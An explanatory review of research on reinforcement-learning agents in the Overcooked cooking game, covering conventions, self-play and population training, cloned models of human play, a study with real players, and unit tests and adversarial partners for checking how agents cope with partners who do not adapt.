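# How agents trained to coordinate cope with partners who will not adapt

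## What a convention is and what it means for a partner not to adapt

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. When two agents have to do a job together, researchers commonly train them with each other until they do it well. During training, the agents settle many small questions in one particular way, such as who fetches, who delivers and who gives way in a narrow passage. They get no practice with a partner who settles those questions differently.

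A new partner who can adapt may compensate for this weakness, and people often do. When the partner never changes its behaviour, only the trained agent can adjust, so the result shows how much it can achieve by adapting on its own. Researchers have run most of these tests in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup.

The term "convention" comes from philosophy, where David Lewis's 1969 account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). On this account, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group whose members want to coordinate and have several workable ways of doing so, which means that every convention could have been different. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands, while others bow or kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if everyone in the group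 does the same.

Only some of what a team learns is conventional in this sense. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that the rules of a task force on everyone from behaviour that depends on what a particular pair settled on. In its running example, two players each pull one of four arms, and they score only if both pull the same arm and that arm carries a prize. If only one arm carries a prize, any sensible pair will end up pulling it, but if two do, the pair has to settle on one. A newcomer who knows the rules can play the first case with anybody, but in the second the rules give no way to choose between the two arms.

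Strangers can sometimes do better by avoiding conventions altogether. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players must pull the same lever to earn a reward. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and a tenth gives 0.9. Two players who learned together will both pull the same one of the nine. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine will match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11, so they should both pull the tenth lever and get 0.9. The paper's name for the strangers' problem, zero-shot coordination, is still used and means working with a partner never met before, without further training. But if the partner always pulls the fourth lever, pulling the tenth earns nothing, and the only good choice is to pull the fourth.

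### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked for an experiment that paired trained agents with a model of human play. The kitchen is a grid, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The cooks put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 time steps. One cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on the tile the cook is facing. Carroll and colleagues scored the agents over 400 steps.

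Five layouts became standard.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the pair has to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Movement, since the cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver | Who does which job |
| Coordination Ring | A single circle of free squares | Travel between two opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | A joint plan for passing things across |
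| Counter Circuit | A narrow circuit around a central counter | Whether to carry onions round or pass them over the counter |

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) calls coordinating movement "low-level" and dividing up tasks "high-level". It also warns that implementations of Overcooked vary vastly in difficulty, so scores in one paper are a poor guide to scores in another. All five layouts have only onions and one recipe. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) concludes that uncertainty about the partner reduces to a purely spatial problem. That seems a little strong, since it may also be unclear whether the partner means to fill a pot or serve a soup, but the cooks never have to agree on what to make.

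Conventions in the kitchen can be very small. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives an example from Counter Circuit. A cook stands just below the right-hand pot, holding an onion and facing left. In a population of trained agents, some prefer to move left from this position and others to turn to the pot above them. A partner who has seen only one of these habits may be in the wrong place for the other.

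### Scoring a pair

Overcooked is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same reward. A partner's unexpected move can therefore lower the agent's score, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can raise it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the common-payoff one, the agent aims for a joint outcome worth 8, but the human takes the wrong branch and both get 1.

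A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation may include what has happened so far as well as the present state of the kitchen. For a pair of policies π and π', write J(π, π') for the expected team reward over a game:

J(π, π') = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state, a is the pair of actions taken in it, R is the team's reward and T is the last step. In Overcooked, J is 20 times the expected number of soups. Some layouts favour one starting position over the other. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, note that assigning the two positions at random makes J(π, π') equal to J(π', π).

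The main training methods differ in which J they optimize. Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself to maximize J(π, π). It does not favor one convention over another that works equally well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to swerve to avoid a collision. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash into each other half the time.

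Population training raises the average of J(π, π') over many different partners. Those partners may be frozen beforehand, as in *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), or may learn alongside the agent. Carroll and colleagues used a version of the second approach. They trained agents in pairs drawn from a population and periodically replaced the worst members with copies of the best, with altered training settings.

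The best response to a partner is the policy π that maximizes J(π, π'). The best response to a set of partners maximizes the average over the set. As Sriraman and colleagues point out, it may score lower with any one member than a policy specialized for that member, because it has to use part of the game to identify its partner.

Cross-play tests how well agents from separate training runs perform together. The results go into a table with one row and one column per agent, where each cell holds that pair's team reward. The numbers below are invented for a ring-shaped kitchen in which agent A always travels clockwise, agent B always travels anticlockwise, and agent C has trained with both.

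| Invented scores | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clockwise) | 200 | 10 | 180 |
| B (anticlockwise) | 10 | 200 | 180 |
| C (trained with A and B) | 180 | 180 | 150 |

The diagonal shows each agent's score in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself. A and B tie for the best self-play score, but when paired with each other they meet head-on in the corridor and deliver almost nothing. An agent can therefore do very well in self-play and still fail with an equally competent partner. C loses 20 points with each of them because it needs a few steps to see which way its partner is going. Two copies of C do even worse because neither starts with a direction of its own.

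Tables of real results can look much like this one, depending on the kitchen layout. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that self-play agents in Counter Circuit averaged 163 with their own partners and 59 with partners they had not trained with. In Cramped Room, the averages were 259 and 257. A low cross-play score shows that the pair failed, but it takes further experiments to determine whether incompatible conventions caused the failure.

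### The partner as part of the kitchen

Learning with a partner who is also learning is difficult because each improvement in one changes what counts as an improvement for the other. A fixed partner, whose policy never changes in response to the trained agent's behavior, removes this difficulty. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*.

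The next state of the kitchen depends on the present state s, the trained agent's action a and the partner's action b. Call the probability of reaching state s' by these T(s' | s, a, b). If the partner's policy π' is given, and for now depends only on the state, one can average over what the partner might do:

T'(s' | s, a) = Σ_b π'(b | s) · T(s' | s, a, b)

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The trained agent is now the only decision-maker, and onions appear in the pot as a regular feature of the kitchen, much as soup is ready after 20 steps. Knott and colleagues describe the partner as having become "part of the environment". If the partner's policy also depends on the past, or if the trained agent does not know which fixed partner it has, the same step works once the partner's memory or identity is added as a hidden part of the state, which the agent has to infer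 from what it observes.

A single-agent problem with finitely many states, actions and steps always has an optimal policy, so a best response to the fixed partner exists. Its score, the maximum of J(π, π') over all π, is the highest any agent can reach with that partner. This maximum may be far below what two good cooks achieve together. In Forced Coordination, it is zero if the partner stands still, since the other cook cannot serve a soup alone. Knott and colleagues mention a partner who occupies the delivery spot, which also keeps the team at zero however well the other cook plays.

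Nobody computes the ceiling exactly in a kitchen of this size. Carroll and colleagues estimated it by training an agent directly with the partner they would later use for the test, and called the result a "gold standard". This estimate can be too low, but not too high, because training may stop short of the true best response. It still helps in interpreting scores. An agent that earns 60 points with a partner whose ceiling is 60 has done as well as possible, while one that earns 120 points under a ceiling of 200 could have earned 80 more.

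### Kinds of partner, and what they require

The simplest fixed partner repeats one action, like the player who always pulls the fourth lever or a cook who never moves. Other fixed partners keep to one role. Teiletche and colleagues scripted one cook that only fetches onions and loads the pot, and another that waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it. Researchers can also take a policy from an earlier training run and freeze it, so that its network no longer updates. They can also imitate people with behaviour cloning, which uses recorded human games to train a network to predict the player's next action from the state of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation, unlike real players, does not learn during a game how to work around an agent's habits.

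Most of these partners respond to events. The cook that waits at the pot moves when the soup is done, so its actions depend on the state of the kitchen and therefore on what the trained agent has been doing. But nothing the trained agent does will make it fetch an onion. A cook that serves when its partner fills and fills when its partner serves is adaptive, because it can switch between at least two conventions depending on what the trained agent does. Sriraman and colleagues formalize the distinction by treating a convention as a set of policies that score well with one another, identified from a cross-play table, and allowing a policy to belong to more than one set. In the invented table, A and B each belong to one convention and C belongs to both.

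A partner with a frozen network is not necessarily fixed in this sense, because a policy with memory can still follow the other player's lead within a game. Sriraman and colleagues train some of their partners to do this. The single-agent argument also covers these partners if the convention they are currently following is treated as a hidden part of the state. But the trained agent's moves can change that convention, so the agent may have to influence it as well as adapt to it to reach the ceiling. The argument does not apply as it stands to a person whose way of responding changes from game to game.

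The trained agent must do all the adjusting when its partner is fixed, and it can do so in three ways. It may have to match the partner's convention, as with the fourth lever or the clockwise cook. It may have to do the work the partner leaves undone. If one cook only loads the pot, for example, the other must fetch the dishes and serve. Knott and colleagues count taking over the partner's tasks as the right response to a cook who stands still or acts at random. Or the agent may have to keep out of the way, for instance when it is blocking a partner who is holding soup and set on delivering it.

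These call for different abilities. To match a convention, an agent must know more than one and notice which is in use. To take over work, it needs skills that it may have had little practice in if its training partners always did that job. Stepping aside is an easy move, but the agent has to interrupt its own task for a few steps. Some partners require two of these at once. The cook that waits to serve needs someone else to fill the pot and a free square from which to reach it, so an agent that loads the third onion and stays where it is has filled the pot but is blocking the cook from reaching it.

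## Self-play and population-trained agents beside a fixed model of human play

By 2019, agents trained mostly against versions of themselves, and never against humans, had beaten human experts at games such as Go and Dota. Carroll and colleagues suggested that this worked because those games are competitive, so a human's mistake only helps the agent. In a common-payoff game, the same mistake lowers the payoff for both players.

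The same point applies to games other than these two trees. Let u(a, b) be the agent's reward when it plays strategy a and the other player plays b. In a two-player competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent can choose the a that maximizes min_b u(a, b), which guarantees it at least that minimum whatever the other player does. In a common-payoff game, self-play looks for a pair (a, b) with a high u(a, b), but a high u(a, b) puts no lower bound on u(a, b'), the reward when the partner plays b' instead.

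In a kitchen example from Carroll and colleagues, one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, the human should fetch the onion and the agent should serve the soup, but the human seems to be going for a dish. An agent that relies on the human to follow the best plan also goes for a dish, and nobody fetches the onion.

### Two models of human play

To test this at scale, Carroll and colleagues needed a partner that played somewhat like a person and could play thousands of games. They recorded pairs of people playing together online, then discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout. They split each layout's games randomly in half and used behaviour cloning to train a separate model of human play on each half.

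One of these, the training model, was available for training agents. The other, the test model, stood in for the human in the final test. They were kept separate because an agent trained and tested with the same model could score well by learning that model's quirks. For each layout, the researchers picked one model of each kind by hand from five attempts. They chose a test model that scored slightly higher than the training model, reasoning that a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates.

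Both models are small neural networks that take in 64 hand-chosen features of the kitchen, such as the relative position of the nearest onion and whether a soup is ready. These features describe only the present moment, so the models cannot learn a partner's habits during a game. When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

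Carroll and colleagues then compared several agents by pairing each with the test model. Most learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

| Agent | How it gets its policy |
|---|---|
| Self-play | PPO with copies of itself |
| Population-trained | PPO within a population of three agents |
| Coupled planner | Searches for the best joint plan for both cooks, again at every step |
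| Imitator | The training model itself, used as the agent |
| Human-trained | PPO with the training model as partner |
| Gold standard | PPO with the test model as partner |

When the researchers paired the human-trained agent with a competent human model from the start, it often learned to let the model earn the reward alone. They therefore began training with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model. They did not need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything without the other.

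### Scores and the gold standard

The agents trained by self-play or in a population did extremely well when paired with themselves. When paired with the test model, they struggled to match even the imitator, which was trained only to copy human play, not to earn reward. The human-trained agent did better than the imitator and the self-play and population agents, and came closer to the gold standard. Results are averages over 100 games of 400 steps, with five training runs for each method.

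Moreira-Kanaley (2022), in *Smart Team Play*, a bachelor's thesis, repeated the experiment in two layouts with three training runs each. The mean scores beside the test model were:

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |
| Population-trained | 70 | 110 |
| Imitator | 127 | 59 |
| Human-trained | 129 | 127 |

The population-trained agent scored about 200 with its own population in both layouts, so it lost 130 points in Asymmetric Advantages and 97 in Coordination Ring when paired with the test model instead. These losses don't show how much the agent did wrong, because the test model may be slow or clumsy. If so, even a perfect partner would score less than 200 with it.

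The gold standard is there to separate these two causes. Write H for the test model, π for the agent and g for the gold-standard agent. The agent's loss then splits into two parts:

J(π, π) − J(π, H) = [J(π, π) − J(g, H)] + [J(g, H) − J(π, H)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains even for an agent trained with H, so it mostly reflects H's weakness. The second is the additional reward the agent could have earned with the same partner. Because g may fall short of the best response, the second bracket may understate this shortfall. Carroll and colleagues found that the gold standard was lower than the self-play scores, so some of the drop came from the human model. Self-play and population-trained agents also scored well below the gold standard, and that part of the drop came from the agents themselves.

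The thesis gives a rough lower bound on the avoidable loss in the same way, since any score achieved with the test model shows that at least that much was possible. In Asymmetric Advantages, the human-trained agent earned 129 and the population-trained agent earned 70, so at least 59 of the 130 lost points were avoidable. In Coordination Ring, at least 17 of the 97 lost points were avoidable. These numbers are fairly uncertain because they come from only three training runs.

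The split depends on self-play having learned the task properly, which was not always the case. Carroll and colleagues found that, in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a team of one agent and the human model outscored a team of two agents. They took this to suggest that the human's role there is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

### A planner with the wrong partner in mind

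The coupled planner doesn't learn, which makes the agent's mistake easier to isolate. It searches for the quickest way for both cooks together to make the next three deliveries, carries out its own first move, and plans again once the partner has moved. Carroll and colleagues found this computation feasible in only two layouts. Two planners together outscored two self-play agents, but a planner paired with the test model scored far below the gold standard. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the plan required the partner to move as efficiently as possible and the test model was much slower.

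A neural network may behave oddly in situations it did not encounter in training. This planner computes a new plan from whatever situation it is in, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its losses. Its plan was wrong because it mispredicted how its partner would act. I think this is the paper's clearest evidence that a mistaken expectation about the partner is enough to hurt performance, though it comes from only two layouts.

 

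Carroll and colleagues also gave a planner a model of its partner. Its score improved when it had the test model's exact policy. It could do much worse with the training model, which was close but not identical, because the two cooks got caught in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. Both cooks always took their most probable action in the planning experiments, so nothing broke the repetition. The human-trained PPO agent learned from an equally imperfect model without this problem, perhaps because that model's actions varied from one game to the next.

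### Why the population did not add variety

In their response to reviewers, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS published with the paper, the researchers wrote that population training is designed to be robust but that they did not find it so. An agent that has practised with several partners ought to depend less on any one of them, but the way the researchers ran the training may explain why the method wasn't robust.

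The population had three agents, all with the same network architecture. In each round, every pair trained together, with one agent learning while the other stayed fixed. A copy of the best performer then replaced the worst. The copy differed only in its training settings, such as the learning rate, each of which had a 33% chance of going up or down by a quarter.

Suppose two of the three agents travel clockwise round Coordination Ring and the third travels anticlockwise. The third collides with both of the others, so it has the lowest average score and is the most likely to be replaced by a copy of a clockwise agent. Changing the copy's learning rate doesn't change its direction. Even without replacement, each agent scores higher by fitting in with the other two. Both selection and learning therefore push the population towards shared habits, and the agents end up practising with partners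 much like themselves.

This explanation is partly inference, because Carroll and colleagues did not measure how alike their agents became. In a thesis experiment that bears on it, Moreira-Kanaley added variety by heavily mutating some members of the population at the start, then trained the population as usual. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents reached their peak after 4 million steps instead of 8 million, but their scores with the test model hardly changed. This is what one would expect if selection and joint training wear away the early differences.

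Leaving out the copying may not be enough either. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) examined five pairs of agents, each trained by self-play with no reward for being different. All five pairs followed similar routines, in which one cook passed over the onions and then a plate while the other filled the pot and served. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) likewise write that agents trained by self-play or population play overfit to their training partners. Their alternative, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with frozen partners instead.

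So the 2019 result is evidence against training with a small population that has no mechanism to make its members differ, but much weaker evidence against training with varied partners. In the thesis, even the small population scored nearly twice as much as self-play in Coordination Ring, and well above the imitator, although it gained almost nothing in Asymmetric Advantages.

### The study with real people

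Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-trained. The human-trained agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some cases it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

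The advantage was smaller with people than with the test model. The researchers guess that people work out an agent's habits during a game and adjust to them, which the test model cannot do. This would help the self-play and population-trained agents most, because their habits require the most adjustment. The two comparisons also used somewhat different agents, which may contribute to the difference. The researchers improved their training settings after the study with people and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study.

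In the reviews NeurIPS (2019) published, one reviewer noted that the error bars in a results figure were clearly apart in only two layouts. Another asked whether playing the layouts in the same order each time let people improve as they went. The fixed order makes it hard to compare layouts, but it is less of a problem for comparing agents, since all three groups played in that order.

The choice of which games to count matters more. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. When those games were included, the human-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The overall test is also weaker than stated. The paper reports F(2, 250) = 4.10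 with p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .02. A person who deliberately gets in the way leaves all the adjusting to the agent, so these games are among the most relevant to the present question, and they weaken the case for the human-trained agent.

The researchers' observations of play help explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so an agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while its partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually stuck to one direction of travel for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, they kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it, though a route one step longer would have avoided the person.

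The human-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it tended to carry onions by the route the person had chosen, but when taking a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even with a person in the way. Carroll and colleagues describe this as taking both leader and follower roles. They present these observations as speculation and did not count how often each behaviour occurred.

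The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people's next actions poorly and often gave high probability to the wrong action, while both human models predicted reasonably well. This fits the idea that an agent trained with agents like itself has, in effect, a bad model of its human partner.

### How much of the loss comes from the cloned partner

The human models sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into the other cook over and over, which could distort these results. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a model take a random action once it had been in the same position for three steps or more. They saw no other significant effect on the model's behaviour.

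*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* traces the problem to the recordings. In 58% of the recorded actions, the person did nothing, possibly because the game moved too quickly for them to react. A model that imitates these recordings stands still most of the time. Lou and colleagues later kept the random-action rule and also removed "stay" from the model's options. The "human proxy" may therefore be noticeably more active in one paper than in another.

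A partner that stands idle lowers every agent's score, including the gold standard's. This can explain why the gold standard is below the self-play scores, but not why a self-play agent earns less than another agent with the same partner. The model's random moves may even help an agent that does not give way. When the two meet head-on in a corridor, the model cannot deliberately give way, but a random step may clear the path.

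The comparison between the human-trained agent and the others is more open to doubt. Its training partner and its test partner were cloned from the same pool of recordings, so they probably shared the habit of standing still. The agent would then have had practice at compensating for an idle partner, which the self-play agent lacked. That skill is useful, but it is different from knowing how people share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training model was very probably closer to the test model than to a real person. The agent's smaller advantage with real people is consistent with this, although people's ability to adapt would produce the same pattern.

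The cloned models also capture only part of how people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by the models and by people in three of the layouts, and found that people's games ranged more widely in the share of deliveries one player made and the share of onions that player put in the pot. The paper concludes that scores with these models cannot give a comprehensive comparison of training methods.

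Gessler and colleagues report that the released agents, including the one trained with a model of human play, stall when a person puts plates on several counters in Cramped Room. They stand in corners or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, so some of the loss in performance may come from unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions.

Researchers still test agents with cloned partners, but often add real people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested its agents with human proxies in all five layouts and with 73 people in two of them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also used both, and counted how often the agent and the person collided for each soup they delivered. A collision count helps with agents like those in Coordination Ring, where the final score may not reflect much of the problem if a patient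 person keeps giving way.

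## Tests with partners who stand still, block the way or insist on a task

A collision count detects one fault that the score can miss. Knott and colleagues wanted to catch many more, including faults too rare to noticeably affect an average. In an invented example, one agent scores 200 points in an ordinary game and nothing when its partner walks away from the keyboard, while a second scores 195 in an ordinary game and 150 when its partner walks away. If one partner in a hundred walks away, the first agent averages 198 and the second about 194.6, so the first has the higher average even though it fails completely with an absent partner.

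A study of ordinary size with real people may include no absent partner at all. In preliminary experiments, researchers found that people's play varied so much that they could learn nothing from it without huge samples. People also change how they play once they have an agent to play with, so before an agent is released, nobody can sample the games it will face.

The researchers therefore borrowed the unit test from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer writes an input that might break a program and the output the program should give. Here the input is a situation in the kitchen, and the expected output is something any sensible cook would do.

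### Three classes of test

In a state test, the right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is. Suppose a pot still needs an onion, the partner already holds a plate, and the agent is well placed to fetch the onion. The agent should fetch it even if there are a few stray dishes on the counters.

In a partner test, the right action depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current situation. For example, if the partner is holding a soup and insists on delivering it, and the agent is in its path, the agent should move.

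In a memory test, the agent has to use the last several steps to tell a partner who has stopped playing from one who is about to move, because the two look the same at any single moment. Once it is clear that nobody is coming for the finished soup, the agent should deliver it.

The whole suite has ten situations:

| Class | Situation | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
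| State | A dish or onion the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Carry on as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
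| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put it on a counter |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over its tasks |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over its tasks |

### From a situation to a score

To build a test, Knott and colleagues chose a general situation, such as a partner who prefers delivering soups. They turned it into one or two exact arrangements of cooks and objects, then set what the agent had to achieve and how soon. They made several versions of each arrangement, moving the cooks and objects slightly, because a trained network may succeed from one square and fail from the next. The score is the average success rate over 50 rollouts, which are short runs of play from the test's starting positions.

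They also watched trained agents play and joined in themselves, deliberately behaving in ways people seldom would. New failures became new tests.

The work began in the 2019 kitchens, so the method might have suited only those. The researchers designed four more kitchens for the main experiments. Bottleneck has a small corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the quickest route for carrying things runs through the middle, which usually has space for one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but awkward to move around.

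To check that the tests could be passed, the researchers ran the suite on a planner they had built by hand. At every step, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, picks one and works out a path. With its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

The planner's 75% is surprising because the planner has no memory apart from a rule that makes it move at random when stuck. The trained agents scored lower, even though their networks carry information forward from earlier steps. An agent can probably take over from an absent partner without noticing the absence, just by doing the most urgent job. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has recognised what kind of partner it has.

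The appendices may contain the clearest case of scores and rewards diverging. They give results for a planner with settings fitted to recorded human play, and for the best cloned human model in each kitchen.

| | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best cloned model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

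The planner passes nearly four times as many state tests, but the two agents' rewards differ by only about 8%, so they look similar in the last column.

### Starting from the middle of human games

Reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to leave a routine that works. The agent then seldom sees the rest of the kitchen, which may be why stray dishes on the counters can stall it. Knott and colleagues tried starting each training game from a position sampled from recorded games between people, a technique they call "diverse starts". This wasn't certain to help, since two people may reach different positions from those a person and an agent reach together.

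The technique improved test results in nearly every combination of test class and training partner. One exception was Center Pots, where agents trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests. Average reward did not improve. The researchers measured it with 20 partners that the agents had not trained with, half of them cloned models and half planners. It stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with planners. In their conference summary, the researchers instead report that reward held steady for agents with one training partner and fell for those with 20. Under either account, someone choosing by average reward would have had no reason to adopt the technique.

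An agent trained with a single planner passed more state tests than one trained with a single clone. The researchers had expected this, because a planner behaves sensibly in positions where a clone has no recordings to imitate. With diverse starts, the advantage more or less disappeared. The planner may have helped mainly by bringing the agent into more parts of the kitchen, which diverse starts could also do. Gessler and colleagues later widened the range of training states in a similar way.

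### More partners, and more varied ones

The researchers expected a population of partners to help most on the partner tests. A population of 20 cloned models improved every measure, including average reward. This is impressive because the clones differed only in their random seeds, and the single clone they were compared with was the best of 20.

With planners, 20 partners were typically no better than one and sometimes worse. This was surprising because the planners varied much more. Some planned one job ahead and others four. They also differed in how readily they gave way after bumping into the other cook and in how often they paused. When fitted to human play, they paused about 60% of the time on average, close to the share of idle actions in the 2019 recordings.

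Knott and colleagues suggest that so much variety made the learning problem too hard, and that a larger network or longer training might solve this. As evidence, they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit and got widely different results. But that shows only that some planners make better training partners than others. The comparison between one planner and 20 also changed both the number of partners and how they were chosen. The single planner was the best fit to human play, while the researchers had set the 20 by hand to differ from one another, so the average quality of the partners may have dropped as their number rose.

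The other results don't settle whether 20 kinds of partner were too many to learn from. Planners with random settings made better training partners than planners chosen for variety, which fits that explanation, but Bottleneck showed strongly opposite results on memory tests and reward. Adding planners, up to 500, slowly raised every measure. If 20 kinds were too many, training with 500 planners should have given worse results, unless most of the added planners closely resembled the existing ones.

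A mixed population of ten clones and ten planners passed about as many tests as 20 clones and earned much more reward, though all of the extra reward came from Bottleneck. The researchers attribute it to the population's resemblance to the partners used to measure reward, which were also half clones and half planners. They call their conclusions about training methods preliminary, which seems right. The evidence that average reward can miss large differences in test scores is much stronger, because several separate comparisons show it.

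### Why not search for the worst partner?

Writing tests by hand is slow, and the list is never complete. In competitive games, researchers can instead train an opponent to make the agent fail, and see what it finds. In a cooperative kitchen, as Knott and colleagues point out, such an adversary can simply stand at the serving counter. In any layout where this blocks every delivery,

min over π' of J(π, π') = 0 for every policy π.

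An expert and an agent that acts at random get the same score, so the test cannot show which is better. Agents cannot learn from it either, because every action leads to the same score.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested seven agents trained by different methods in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. They trained an unrestricted adversary for each agent. All seven agents scored zero, including one that had earned 0.98 in self-play, because the adversaries stopped collecting coins.

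Their remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be a best response to some partner. The adversary learns to earn reward with a third agent, and training adjusts that third agent until the habits the adversary picks up with it work badly with the agent under test. In Cramped Room, the method found a partner with which a self-play agent earned 4.6 points, compared with 240 when paired with itself. The self-play agent's routine had both cooks circling clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. Random pairing may rarely reveal this clash of conventions, since separately trained agents in Gessler's experiment did almost as well together in this kitchen as with their own partners.

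The condition, taken literally, rules out less than it appears to. If the third agent blocks the serving counter, every policy earns zero with it, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to it. The training procedure probably avoids this in practice, because an adversary cannot learn to sabotage from a partner if none of its actions with that partner change the reward.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary differently. It can only choose among partners that a frozen generative model produces, and that model has learned from cooperative play. Even so, an adversary rewarded for low scores kept returning to poor partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. They got better results by having it maximize regret, which they define as

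J(π', π') − J(π, π'),

the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. Two idle cooks earn nothing, so an idle partner can never produce positive regret, and the adversary has no reason to pick it. In a test with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two possible soups, though there was no significant difference in Counter Circuit.

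However, this measure ignores the absent partner, one of the cases the 2021 suite was built to include. A cook in Counter Circuit can make soup alone, so the best possible score with an idle partner is above zero, even though two idle partners together score zero (J(π', π') = 0). An agent that waits forever for its partner to move loses all of those points, but the regret formula counts none of them. Subtracting the agent's score from the best possible score instead would count the loss and still disregard a partner who makes reward impossible, but it would require estimating that best score for every partner the adversary tries.

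### When there is more than one right answer

Knott and colleagues kept a test only if the correct behaviour was clear. In one state test, for example, the partner holds a plate and the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner's hands were empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. They discarded such ambiguous cases, which they say were fairly rare.

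Those are the cases where conventions matter. In the terms of Shih and colleagues, the suite covers behaviour that the rules of the task force on everyone, and leaves out most of what partners have to settle between themselves. The agents often failed where there was nothing to negotiate, so their low scores point to a more basic weakness than having learned the wrong convention. An agent could also pass all ten situations and still be unable to follow a partner who always travels anticlockwise.

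The researchers suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. That would avoid failing an agent unfairly, but it would also pass an agent that fetches a dish even though its partner always fetches it. To detect this mistake, the tester must know the partner's habits in advance, as with the scripted cooks of Teiletche and colleagues. One of these cooks loads the onions and starts the pot but never serves.

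Later work seems to have taken up the idea of such tests more than the suite itself. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates part of the selection by running a varied set of policies on each candidate case and keeping the solvable cases that many of them fail. A case with a blocked serving counter would be excluded because no policy could solve it. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural testing of AI agents in general, proposes using test results as training signals and then testing again. This would need some care with a suite of ten known situations, since an agent trained on them might learn those ten and little else.

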